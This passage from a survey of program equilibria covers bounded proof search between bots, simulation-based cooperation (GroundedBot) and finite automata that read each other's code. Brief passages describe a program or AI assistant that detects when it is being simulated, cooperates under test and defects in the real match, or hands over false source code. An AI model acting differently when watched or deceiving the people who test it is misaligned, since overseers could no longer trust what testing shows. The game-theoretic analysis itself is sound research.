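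According to Critch, Fortnow's equilibria, like Tennenholtz's, depend on comparing the texts of two programs. This comparison is quick, but it fails when the opponent's program is written differently. A player penalized for computation time has to weigh it against searching for a proof, which takes longer.

### A failed search can be too expensive to certify

When proofs can be any length, PA cannot prove of any sentence that it has no proof. But if a sentence has no proof of at most k symbols, S can prove this by checking every text of up to k symbols. The length of that proof matters because the programs can only use proofs that fit their budgets.

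Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that a proof of what a program will do can be too long for the program to find. When AntiBot plays a copy of itself, it searches for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

1. Suppose that S has such a proof. AntiBot then finds it and cooperates, so S has proved something false. If S is sound, this cannot happen.
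2. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects.
3. So it is true that AntiBot defects, but S has no proof of this with at most k symbols.

AntiBot defects only because its search failed. If S could always prove in at most k symbols what a program does after a failed search with budget k, it could prove in at most k symbols that AntiBot defects, which contradicts the third step. S can still prove that AntiBot defects, but only in more than k symbols.

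The statement that AntiBot defects amounts to "this sentence has no proof of at most k symbols", which is Gödel's sentence with a limit on proof length. Unlike Gödel's sentence, it has a proof, but that proof is longer than k symbols, so AntiBot cannot find it.

### DupocBot against CupodTrollBot

Duclaux and colleagues found the same difficulty in matches between less contrived programs. CupodTrollBot cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, but it recognises CupodBot by searching for a proof:

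*If S has a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent's text is CupodBot's, defect; otherwise cooperate.*

CupodTrollBot cooperates with DupocBot whatever the budget, because it defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent's text is CupodBot's, and a sound system has no such proof about DupocBot. DupocBot also cooperates if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot will, but this requires proving that a search with the same budget k fails. Nobody knows whether that proof fits within k symbols. If it does, both players get 2. If it does not, DupocBot defects, and its author gets 3 while the author of CupodTrollBot gets −1.

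The question is hard because it is tied to the consistency of S. Con(n) is the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". If S had a contradiction somewhat shorter than k, it could prove anything within k symbols, including the false claim that DupocBot's text is CupodBot's. A few added lines therefore turn a proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails into a proof that S has no such contradiction. So if DupocBot finds its proof, S can prove Con(n) for an n slightly below k in slightly more than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues use the name "bounded consistency problem" for the question of whether proofs of about this length exist.

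### How long is a proof of bounded consistency?

For each n, S can prove Con(n) by a finite check. Harvey Friedman (in unpublished work from 1979) and Pavel Pudlák (in 1986) showed that any proof of Con(n) in S must have at least nᵋ symbols, where ε is some fixed positive number. If ε were ½, for example, a proof of Con(1,000,000) would need at least 1,000 symbols.

This lower bound implies the second incompleteness theorem, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains. If S had a single proof that Con(n) holds for every n, it could prove each instance by substituting a number, which takes about log n symbols. For large n this is less than the lower bound nᵋ, so S has no such proof.

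In the other direction, Pudlák showed that the length of the shortest proof of Con(n) grows no faster than a polynomial in n, a result that *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) reports for PA. A proof of at most n symbols cannot contain a formula with more than n symbols, so the proof of Con(n) can define truth for formulas up to that length and show that each step of such a proof preserves truth. This avoids listing every text, which would take exponentially many symbols.

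These two bounds do not determine the outcome of the match. Suppose k is 10¹², ε is ½, and the polynomial is n². DupocBot then needs a proof between 10⁶ and 10²⁴ symbols long, and its budget falls within that range.

*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) gives sharper bounds for proof systems with an additional rule, which lets a proof name an object after showing that it exists. In these systems, the shortest proof has at least about n/(log n)² symbols. For certain systems with finitely many axioms, its length is also at most proportional to n. This upper bound doesn't cover PA, which has infinitely many axioms. Even a proof whose length is proportional to n could be too long for a program with a budget of n symbols, for example if it had 5n symbols.

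If DupocBot had a larger budget than its opponent, exceeding a suitable polynomial in k, it could prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails, and it would cooperate. Its author would then get 2, but might have got 3 with a smaller budget. A stronger proof system would have the same effect. In S plus the axiom that S is consistent, Con(n) has a proof of only about log n symbols, because the axiom covers every n. However, the programs that Duclaux and colleagues study all search in the same system with the same budget.

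An opponent with a stronger system is probably much harder to predict. According to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), Pudlák conjectures that a system T has no proofs of length polynomial in n that rule out contradictions of at most n symbols in T plus the axiom that T is consistent. When a search in PA+1 fails, a program that searches in PA can still prove that it fails, but if Pudlák is right, the budget the program needs may grow faster than any polynomial in its opponent's budget.

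PrudentBot runs its second check in PA+1. With a budget, its behavior also depends on whether proofs of failed searches fit into that budget. Against DupocBot, for example, the second check requires a proof that DupocBot's search fails when DupocBot plays DefectBot. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version of PrudentBot with a budget exists, and Duclaux and colleagues constructed one that runs both checks in S. For large k, this version cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy if the proofs fit into its budget. If they do not, it defects against both, as an unlimited PrudentBot would if it ran both checks in PA.

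### DupocBot against CupodBot

The match between DupocBot and CupodBot also depends on failed searches, but Duclaux and colleagues found a way to avoid the question of proof length. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that for large k DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. They saw that symmetry would nearly prove this, since CupodBot's rule is DupocBot's with the two actions exchanged. However, the proof system might not treat the actions alike. For example, if it represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, a proof about one action may be shorter than the corresponding proof about the other.

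Duclaux and colleagues therefore built a proof system in which the exchange works exactly. They added two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols everywhere in a proof produces another proof with the same number of symbols, because the axioms of PA do not contain them, the added axiom remains an axiom, and every logical step remains valid. Duclaux and colleagues also had to name programs so that the exchange turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

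The outcome then follows in three steps:

1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. Exchanging the actions turns it into a proof that DupocBot defects, which is what CupodBot searches for. Either both searches succeed or both fail.
2. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot is unexploitable, so this is impossible.
3. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action. DupocBot's author gets 3 and CupodBot's author gets −1.

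This holds for every budget k, as long as both programs have the same one. It settles the conjecture for this proof system, but the first step may fail in a system that treats the actions differently.

### DIMCID

Counting symbols also corrected an error about a program that seemed easy to understand. Critch and colleagues designed DIMCID to forestall exploitation:

*If S has a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent defects if I cooperate, defect; otherwise cooperate.*

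Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for any given opponent, DIMCID defects once k, the limit on its reasoning, is large enough. This includes CooperateBot, which cooperates whatever DIMCID does. The match between these two programs was set as an easy exercise, with mutual cooperation as the answer. That answer seems right because CooperateBot never defects, but it is wrong for large k.

In logic, "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" is true whenever DIMCID does not cooperate. Let p mean that DIMCID defects and q that its opponent defects. DIMCID's condition is then equivalent to "p or q". If p has a proof of at most k/2 symbols, adding a few symbols gives a proof of "p or q", which is at most k symbols long when k is large. DIMCID would then find this proof and defect, making p true. By the bounded Löb theorem, S therefore proves p for all large k, regardless of the opponent's action.

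DIMCID thus earns 3 against CooperateBot, so its author exploits the other player rather than preventing exploitation. The result also answers another of the open problems, which is what happens when DupocBot plays DIMCID. Since DIMCID defects, DupocBot finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates, so it defects too and both players get 0.

CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", does not have this problem. Adding a few symbols to a proof that CIMCIC defects would turn it into a proof of that condition. If the longer proof fitted into the budget, CIMCIC would cooperate and the original proof would be wrong. In a sound system, any proof that CIMCIC defects must therefore be long enough that adding those symbols exceeds the budget.

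### Checking the outcomes by computer

The mistake about DIMCID suggests that intuition is unreliable in this subject. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a formal proof only if every step is correct, whoever wrote it. The project has about 159,000 lines, of which 96,000 prove the polynomial bound on E. Language models wrote most of the code, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove. A reader still has to judge whether the definitions, ten of them new, describe the programs and proofs as intended.

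Twelve programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CupodTrollBot and CIMCIC, form 78 pairs, counting each program's pairing with its own copy. Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome of 69 pairs for large k. For the other nine, they proved only what happens if certain proofs do or do not fit into the budget. All nine pairs include DupocBot or CIMCIC, the two programs that require a proof before they cooperate. For their experiments, Duclaux and colleagues usually assume that the proofs do not fit, but they present this as a convention, not a result. All the outcomes hold for one proof system and one way of counting symbols, and they come from a recent preprint.

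The match between CupodBot and CIMCIC, another open problem of Critch and colleagues, is among the nine. For large k it has three possible outcomes:

| What the programs can prove within k symbols | CupodBot | CIMCIC | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIMCIC proves that CupodBot cooperates if CIMCIC does | cooperates | cooperates | 2, 2 |
| CIMCIC does not, but CupodBot proves that CIMCIC defects | defects | defects | 0, 0 |
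| Neither finds its proof | cooperates | defects | −1, 3 |

Without a budget, CIMCIC follows the same rule as FairBot, so it defects against the trusting program, which cooperates. With a budget, the outcome no longer follows from this equivalence, because converting a proof for one rule into a proof for the other takes extra symbols. Swapping cooperation and defection does not settle the outcome either, because the swap does not turn CIMCIC into CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues showed that if either program finds its proof, then S has a proof, about k symbols long, of its own consistency up to about k symbols.

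## Running the opponent's program without reading it

A program that searches for proofs about its opponent needs code that it can reason about. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, even though a computer can run it. A program has black-box access to its opponent if it can run the opponent's program on inputs of its choice and observe the resulting actions, but cannot read the code.

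### What black-box access reveals

If two programs return the same action on every input, a program with black-box access gets the same answers from both and must treat them alike. A player can therefore reword his program without lowering his payoff, as long as its behavior stays the same.

However, nobody could write the self-recognising program E if programs could only run their opponents' code without reading it, because no series of runs can distinguish E from Z, which behaves like E on every input.

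Cooper and colleagues explain that running the opponent's program on freely chosen inputs can still reveal something about its text. Suppose the opponent's program runs whatever program it receives and copies the answer. If its input is the program "cooperate if the opponent's text has an even number of symbols", it applies this test to its own text and returns the result. Cooper and colleagues therefore let a program run its opponents only on the programs in the match, or on other programs that obey the same restriction.

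### Two programs that run each other

CopyBot is the simplest program that uses black-box access:

*Run the opponent's program on my text and return its action.*

An opponent that always cooperates gets 2 against CopyBot, and one that always defects gets 0. But two CopyBots playing each other never halt, like Howard's two programs that simulate each other.

Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) repairs this with a small probability ε of not simulating at all. GroundedBot, short for "ε-grounded FairBot", follows this rule:

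*With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise run the opponent's program on my text and return its action.*

The rule resembles tit-for-tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round.

When GroundedBot meets its copy, each program in the chain of simulations stops with probability ε. The chain therefore reaches n simulations with probability (1−ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The average number of simulations is

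(1−ε) + (1−ε)² + (1−ε)³ + … = (1−ε)/ε.

The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating anything, and every earlier program copies that action. Both players therefore get 2, whatever the value of ε. The two programs can use different values of ε, and only one value needs to be positive. For example, CopyBot and GroundedBot halt and cooperate with each other.

### When cooperation is the best reply

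Suppose player 1 submits GroundedBot and player 2's program cooperates with it with probability q. GroundedBot simulates player 2's program on the same input that player 2's program receives in the match, which is GroundedBot's text, so the simulated program also cooperates with probability q. GroundedBot therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1−ε)q.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, player 2 gains 3 when GroundedBot cooperates and loses 1 when his own program cooperates. His average payoff is

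3[ε + (1−ε)q] − q = 3ε + q(2−3ε).

If ε is below 2/3, this payoff rises with q, so player 2 does best by always cooperating, which earns him 2. If ε is exactly 2/3, he gets 2 whatever he does. If ε is 0.8, he does better by always defecting, which earns him 2.4. Two GroundedBots therefore form a program equilibrium if ε is positive and at most 2/3, which is also the range Oesterheld gives.

Unlike FairBot, GroundedBot is slightly exploitable, because it cooperates with a defector with probability ε. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the simulations longer:

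| ε | Average number of simulations against a copy | Payoff of an opponent that always defects | GroundedBot's payoff against that opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

*Robust program equilibrium* extends the construction to other two-player games. It turns a strategy for the repeated game into a program that plays the strategy's opening move when it does not simulate the opponent. When it does simulate, the program replies to the simulated move as the strategy would reply to the opponent's last move. The program inherits properties of the strategy, such as how far an opponent can exploit it. Filan (2026), in *49*, a podcast episode with Oesterheld as the guest, notes that the construction does not fit the strategy "repeat my last move if the opponent cooperated, otherwise switch", because that strategy also depends on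 the player's own last move.

### Should a program exploit an unconditional cooperator?

Like FairBot, GroundedBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so its author earns 2 instead of 3. In the conversation with Filan, Oesterheld says this may be sensible because the opponent's author may have drawn CooperateBot at random from a list of programs. The first program on the list always cooperates, and each later one runs the opponent on the program before it and copies the answer.

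Suppose the author draws the first program with probability ε, the second with probability ε(1−ε), the third with probability ε(1−ε)², and so on. A player who defects against one of these programs gains 1 if the author has drawn it. If the author has drawn the next program on the list, the player loses 3, because that program copies his defection. Since the next program is 1−ε times as likely, the player gains on average from defecting only if 3(1−ε) is less than 1, which again means ε is above 2/3.

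Filan objects that most things that "cooperate" unconditionally, such as a water bottle, are not part of anybody's strategy, and that a player who treated them all as possible tests would do badly. Oesterheld agrees that a program that exploits CooperateBot and still cooperates robustly with its own copy would be desirable, but he thinks it is difficult to design one.

### Three or more players

With three players, GroundedBot could run both of its opponents with probability 1−ε. Each run then starts 2(1−ε) further runs on average. If ε is 0.1, that average is 1.8, so the tenth level of simulation has about 357 runs on average, and the number keeps growing at deeper levels.

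These programs may never halt. A program halts if it does not simulate, or if both of its simulations halt, so the probability h of halting satisfies

h = ε + (1−ε)h².

The two solutions are 1 and ε/(1−ε). Cooper and colleagues show that if ε is below ½, the probability of halting is at most ε/(1−ε). With ε = 0.1, three such programs halt with probability at most 1/9.

Running one randomly chosen opponent avoids this growth and is enough in some games. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator provides 1 to every player, while a defector keeps 2. If each program copies a randomly chosen opponent, no player gains by defecting as long as ε is at most 1/3. A program that detects a defection need not identify who started it, because its own defection hurts both other players.

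The method fails when a punishment must target a particular player. In another game, players 2 and 3 each choose between giving everyone 3 and taking 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish either of them by transferring 3 from that player to the other. If player 1 runs only player 2's program and it defects, player 2 may have defected first, or may be punishing player 3 for defecting in a further simulation. If player 1 punishes the wrong player, the transfer rewards the original defector.

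### Simulation with shared randomness

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all programs the same random sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If this count, T, is 0, the program acts without simulating. Otherwise it runs every program, including itself, on shortened copies of the sequence, for which the count is lower.

Suppose that ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.05, so that T is 2.

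1. The program runs all the programs on the sequence starting at 0.05. Their count is 0, so they act without simulating, as in the first round of a repeated game.
2. It runs all the programs on the sequence starting at 0.4. Their count is 1, so they respond to the first round.
3. It chooses its own action in response to both rounds.

The count falls with every level of simulation, so there are never more than T levels. The program also observes each player's action in every earlier round, so it can identify the player who defected first.

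The number of runs still grows quickly if each simulation starts from scratch. With three programs and T = 10, a single program starts 4¹⁰ − 1 runs, more than a million. But only 30 of them differ, one for each program in each of the ten rounds. If the computer stores and reuses each result, the average running time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε, provided the programs' rules for responding to earlier rounds are quick to compute.

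The programs also have private random numbers. A program that used them to choose its action could act differently in the match than in the simulations. The other programs therefore observe only that it has used private numbers, and can punish it for that.

Cooper and colleagues use this construction to prove a folk theorem. Simulating programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their random choices, as long as each player gets more than his minimax value. In one respect this goes further than Tennenholtz's theorem for programs that compare texts, because his programs randomise separately. The two friends who want to eat together can now use the shared sequence as a coin toss and get 1.5 each on average.

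The players could create the shared sequence themselves by each putting a random string into their program. The programs would combine the strings so that the result was random even if only one of the strings was. But finite strings allow only finitely many rounds. A program in the last possible round cannot be inside a simulation, so it can defect without anyone observing it. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make this impractical to exploit, but they leave the question open.

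### What simulation cannot sustain without shared randomness

If there is no shared sequence, each program draws its own and passes shortened copies to the programs it simulates. A player can then submit a program that defects when the number that follows the first number below ε is less than q. Shortening the sequence never removes this number, so within one opponent's simulations the program defects either in every round or in none. The opponent therefore observes a defection with probability at most q, independently of whether the program defects in the match itself.

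In a trust game that Cooper and colleagues analyse, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Money that he sends doubles to $6, and player 2 either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose that the players want player 1 to send the money and player 2 to return $4, which leaves player 2 with $2. If player 2's program is greedy with probability q, and player 1's program keeps the money whenever it observes greed, player 2 gets on average

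(1−q)(2+4q) dollars.

With q = ¼, this is $2.25, so player 2 gains by deviating. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs of this kind can sustain an outcome only if no player gains from such a deviation at any q, and that a very similar condition is sufficient.

In this game, however, another pair of programs succeeds using simulation. Player 2's program always returns $4, and player 1's program runs it twice with separate random numbers and sends the money only if both runs return $4. If player 2 deviates, he gets (1−q)²(2+4q), which is never more than $2. The two runs don't trigger further simulations, because player 2's program simulates nothing.

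The Prisoner's Dilemma is also unaffected. Each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends only on his own action and one that depends only on the opponent's, so average payoffs do not depend on whether punishments coincide with defections. For games of this kind, including the one in which player 1 transfers money between the others, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that holds even without shared randomness. It covers all payoffs that players can reach by randomising separately and that exceed their minimax values.

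Programs that only simulate their opponents cannot reach certain outcomes. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects takes 14 and leaves cooperators with nothing. At most two pirates can do this, and pirate 1 has priority. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everybody gets 9, whatever the third does.

Programs that compare one another's texts can sustain full cooperation. Each cooperates if all three texts match and otherwise hires a lawyer, so a pirate who deviates alone gets 9 instead of 10.

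If the pirates' programs instead simulate with separate random numbers, pirate 1 gains by deviating and defecting with probability ¾. Each of the others then responds independently with probability at most ¾. If their response is to hire a lawyer, both hire one only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average. If their response is to defect, he gets about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no simulating programs, however elaborate, can sustain full cooperation among the pirates, provided that the programs do not punish others by never halting. Comparing the programs' texts reveals that a player has submitted a different program, whereas a simulation shows only a sample of the program's actions.

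### Simulating programs against proving programs

Two players who avoid text comparison may still choose different methods. Oesterheld shows that GroundedBot and FairBot cooperate with each other. Let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that GroundedBot cooperates whatever its random draw. FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves B, so A ↔ □B. GroundedBot either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot, so A → B. PA proves both statements, so it proves □B → B and, by Löb's theorem, B. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, and GroundedBot does too.

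CIMCIC looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". That statement follows directly from GroundedBot's rule, so the proof does not require Löb's theorem here.

PrudentBot, however, defects against GroundedBot, because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and GroundedBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. PrudentBot's author gets 3ε and GroundedBot's author gets −ε. Oesterheld changes the test so that PrudentBot accepts an opponent that defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1−ε, for example if ε is 0.1 and θ is 0.9.

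The self-recognising program E remains incompatible with all of these. Against GroundedBot, it gets 3ε.

### Simulation at a price

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and has to pay to do so. In one example, Alice considers letting an AI assistant from the company Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If she trusts Bobble and the assistant cooperates, each side gains $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses her savings and Bobble takes $150,000. If she walks away, both get nothing. Without simulation, Bobble would defect so often that Alice would walk away.

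Now suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant and find out what it will do. If she always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save the money by not simulating. There is an equilibrium in which both randomise:

- Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts blindly. Bobble then gets $25,000 on average whether it cooperates or defects.
- Bobble defects with probability 7%. Simulation then saves Alice an average of $7,000, exactly its price.

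Alice gets $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. There is also still an equilibrium in which Alice walks away without simulating. Lowering the price of simulation makes Bobble more trustworthy without making Alice simulate more often. At $1,000, Bobble defects only 1% of the time, while Alice still simulates with probability 5/6 because that probability depends on Bobble's payoffs, which have not changed.

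Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, sufficiently cheap simulation allows an equilibrium that is better for both players. In other games, simulation can harm both. For example, two people could earn 100 each from a joint business, but one of them has to protect her profits with a four-letter password. If her partner can simulate her choice of password, he will steal her profits, so she refuses to join the business.

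This kind of simulation does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulating player always chooses the best reply to the action she observes, which is defection in either case. GroundedBot achieves cooperation because its code commits its author to copying the simulated action, even when defection would give a higher payoff.

### Long runs and opponents that detect a simulation

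With ε = 0.01, two GroundedBots run each other 99 times on average before returning the obvious answer. Oesterheld suggests to Filan that a compiler, the software that prepares a program for running, could recognise this pattern and either draw the number of simulations at random in a single step or return cooperation directly. But this requires reading the opponent's code, and it works only for patterns that the compiler recognises.

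A time limit on simulation can make a program defect even when both programmers wanted to cooperate. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, describes BudgetBot, which copies its opponent's action but defects if the simulation takes too long. Suppose its limit allows 50 calls to GroundedBot. With ε = 0.01, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 calls stops the chain and BudgetBot defects. With ε = 0.1, the chance is only about 0.5%.

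The post also describes running the opponent against CooperateBot as a way to try to avoid nested simulations. If the opponent cooperates, it presumably does not exploit cooperators. This test is quick, but an opponent that reads its input can recognize CooperateBot, or any other stand-in, and cooperate in the test, then defect in the match. GroundedBot avoids this problem by running the opponent on GroundedBot's own text, so the opponent gets the same input in the simulation and in the match.

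This protection fails if the opponent's program can use anything besides its input, such as a clock or a count of the programs already running. The program could then cooperate whenever it detected a simulation and defect in the match. This is an undetectable deviation, a change in behaviour that leaves what the other player observes unchanged. If the program always distinguished simulations from the match, its author would get 3 against GroundedBot every time, and GroundedBot's author would get −1.

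Kovařík and colleagues also assume that Bobble's assistant either does not learn that Alice is simulating it or cannot react. They expect this to become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable and the situations more complicated. Bobble could also give Alice false source code or change the program after she has tested it.

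## Reading the opponent's code with a finite automaton

A finite automaton reads the opponent's entire code, but it retains only its current state, which holds too little of the code to run it. A program with black-box access has nearly the opposite limitation.

An automaton has a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol, and an action for each state. It reads the opponent's code once, from left to right, and takes the action assigned to the state in which it ends.

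Suppose that codes are strings of 0s and 1s. The following automaton starts in state a and cooperates if the code contains two 1s in a row.

| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Action if the code ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: the last symbol was not 1 | a | b | defect |
| b: the last symbol was 1 | a | c | defect |
| c: two 1s in a row have occurred | c | c | cooperate |

The automaton starts in state a. On the code 01011, it moves to a, b, a, b and then c, so it cooperates. On 01010, it ends in a and defects.

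An automaton takes one step per symbol, so it always halts, and two automata that read each other's codes cannot get stuck in an infinite regress. To check whether two automata behave alike, one can run both on the same strings and note which pairs of states they reach. An automaton with three states and one with four have only 12 possible pairs. They behave alike if their actions agree in every pair that some string can reach.

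### What an automaton can check

Several simple checks need few states:

| Does the code … | States needed |
|---|---|
| begin with a given string of n symbols? | n + 2 |
| contain a given string of n symbols? | n + 1 |
| have a number of symbols divisible by m? | m |
| have at most 50 symbols? | 52 |

An automaton that checks whether a code begins with a given string of n symbols has one state for each number of symbols matched so far, from 0 to n, and another for a mismatch. One that counts modulo m has a state for each remainder.

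Matching nested brackets is harder because a reader has to keep track of how many brackets are still open, as in ((x+1)*2). Suppose an automaton has 100 states and reads strings of 0 to 100 opening brackets. There are 101 of these strings, so two of them, with i and j brackets, lead to the same state. If i closing brackets follow each, the first string is balanced and the second is not, but the automaton gives the same answer to both.

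A finite automaton cannot tell in general whether a text in a language with nested brackets is a valid program. It can if the rules limit nesting to a depth d. It then needs d + 2 states to track the brackets, one for each number of open brackets from 0 to d and one for errors.

The bracket argument is a case of a general test, the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two beginnings of a text must lead to different states if some continuation requires different answers for the two. An automaton can make a check only if this rule sorts all beginnings into finitely many classes. In a forum discussion of finite-state agents, Vardhan says they differ from Turing machines because their memory is bounded by construction, whereas a Turing machine's tape is unbounded.

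The same limit prevents an automaton from executing code. Consider programs of the form

*If "u" = "v", cooperate; otherwise defect,*

where u and v stand for any strings of 0s and 1s. These programs ignore their opponent and always halt. There are 128 strings of seven 0s and 1s, so an automaton with 100 states must be in the same state after reading two different strings in the place of u. If the rest of the text is also the same, with the first of these strings in the place of v, one program cooperates and the other defects. The automaton cannot tell them apart.

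### Automata that read past moves

Game theorists more often use automata to respond to an opponent's past moves. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) has two automata play infinitely many rounds, with the same payoffs as here. Each automaton takes the action of its current state, reads the opponent's move and goes to its next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A strategy that punishes each defection for three rounds needs at least four.

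Rubinstein's players want the highest average payoff and, among automata that achieve it, the one with the fewest states. They must also have no reason to change their automaton at any later stage. Under these conditions they cannot cooperate in every round. Two tit-for-tat automata, for example, would always cooperate, so neither would ever use its defecting state. Either player could therefore drop that state and still get a payoff of 2, but could then no longer punish a defector.

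A threat survives only if the automaton also uses the punishing state in normal play. The players then get either 0 each or a pair of average payoffs on the line between (0, 2) and (2, 0), excluding its ends. For example, each player averages 1 if they take turns defecting while the other cooperates.

*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) derives strong conditions on the equilibria of such games. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) shows that the folk theorem holds again if using more memory lowers a player's payoff and players can choose their automata at random. *Games between Programs* (Wolfram, 2026) ranks programs by their total payoffs in repeated Matching Pennies, where one player wins if the two actions match and the other wins if they differ.

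In all these games, a player can drop an unused state without changing anything the opponent's automaton reads. But an automaton that reads his code may respond to the change, even though he would have taken the same actions.

### Automata that read each other's codes

A program game can use automata in two ways. The players can submit automata that read each other's codes, or they can submit ordinary programs while one fixed automaton reads both codes.

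Vartiainen's lecture slides *Program equilibria and complexity* (2007) have two players submit automata, each of which reads the other's code and takes an action in the base game. A player receives the payoff from that game minus a penalty that never falls as the number of states in his automaton rises. The slides sketch some arguments but give no full proofs.

The slides do not fix a particular encoding but make two assumptions about it:

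- If two codes have the same length and differ only in their final symbol, the automata they describe take different actions on every input.
- An automaton with more states never has a shorter code than one with fewer states.

Under the first assumption, an opponent must take the last symbol of the code into account, because it can reverse everything the automaton does. When the base game has two actions, at most two codes can be identical except for their last symbol, because three automata cannot all take different actions.

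Vartiainen applies the model to Matching Pennies, in which the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. In equilibrium in the ordinary game, both players choose each action half the time and get 0 on average. But if they submit automata and nothing is deducted from their payoffs for using them, there is no equilibrium, even if they choose their automata at random.

The argument relies on a lemma: for any finite list of opposing automata, some automaton wins against all of them. The slides state it without proof, but it is plausible, because an automaton cannot follow the workings of a much larger one, while the larger one has room to store a response to each code on the list. The rest of the argument can be completed as follows:

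1. A player may choose among infinitely many automata, but some finite list of them contains his choice 99% of the time.
2. The opponent can submit an automaton that wins against the whole list, so he can get at least 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 on average.
3. The same holds for 99.9% and for any higher percentage below 100. In an equilibrium, each player would therefore have to get 1.
4. This is impossible, because the two payoffs add up to 0.

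The players cannot protect themselves by randomising, because they choose their automata before the automata read the codes, and the code reveals the choice. An automaton in this model takes a definite action in each state. If it could toss a coin after reading the code, two automata that ignored the codes and tossed coins would be in equilibrium, as in the ordinary game.

### What the cost of states changes

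Vartiainen shows that an equilibrium exists if the cost grows without limit as automata get larger. Suppose that each state costs 0.1. A player who submits the smallest automaton, which has one state, gets at least −1 − 0.1 = −1.1. A player who submits an automaton with 22 states gets at most 1 − 2.2 = −1.2, even if he always wins. No player would therefore submit an automaton with 22 or more states. This leaves finitely many automata, so John Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which the players may randomise.

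According to the slides, the players' payoffs in Matching Pennies approach −1 as the cost becomes very small, rather than returning to their average of 0. When automata are free, −1 is a player's worst possible payoff. Vartiainen attributes the losses to more intense competition that uses up resources.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose that the larger automaton always wins, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and each state reduces its player's payoff by 0.01. Each player picks a size between 1 and 200 states at random. An automaton with 120 states wins about 60% of the time, for an average of 0.2, but loses 1.2 for its states, leaving −1. An automaton with 10 states wins about 5% of the time, for an average of −0.9, and loses 0.1 for its states, which also leaves about −1. Every size up to 200 gives roughly the same payoff, and larger automata do worse. If the deduction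 per state falls to 0.001, the players use automata of up to 2,000 states and still get about −1.

The slides' assumption about cost contradicts the result that both payoffs approach −1. The slides define the cost as a small number multiplied by a bounded function of the automaton, so the total cost approaches 0 as the small number does. Since the winnings in Matching Pennies add up to 0, the two payoffs would also add up to nearly 0 and could not both approach −1. The result can hold only if the function is unbounded, as Vartiainen assumes when showing that an equilibrium exists.

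Reading codes has the opposite effect in a coordination game where both players get 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Two players who each toss a coin get 0.5 on average. According to the slides, the best payoff with automata in a symmetric equilibrium (where both players follow the same strategy) approaches 1 as the cost approaches 0.

Differences between their codes can help the players choose different actions. Suppose the codes of ten automata contain different serial numbers, and each automaton takes action A against a lower number and B against a higher one. If each player picks one of the ten at random, they fail to coordinate only when they pick the same one, so they get 0.9 on average before costs. With a hundred such automata, they get 0.99.

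### Can an automaton recognise its own code?

Vartiainen's slides do not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Tennenholtz's program E sustains cooperation by recognising its own text. This raises the question of whether an automaton could do the same. Say that an automaton accepts a string if it cooperates after reading it. The following argument, which is not taken from a published source, shows that an automaton that accepts one string of L symbols and no other needs at least L + 2 states.

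1. Follow the automaton as it reads the string. It is in some state before the first symbol and after each of the L symbols, which makes L + 1 moments.
2. Suppose that it is in the same state at two of these moments. One could then cut out the symbols between them, and the automaton would accept the shorter string too. So the L + 1 states are all different.
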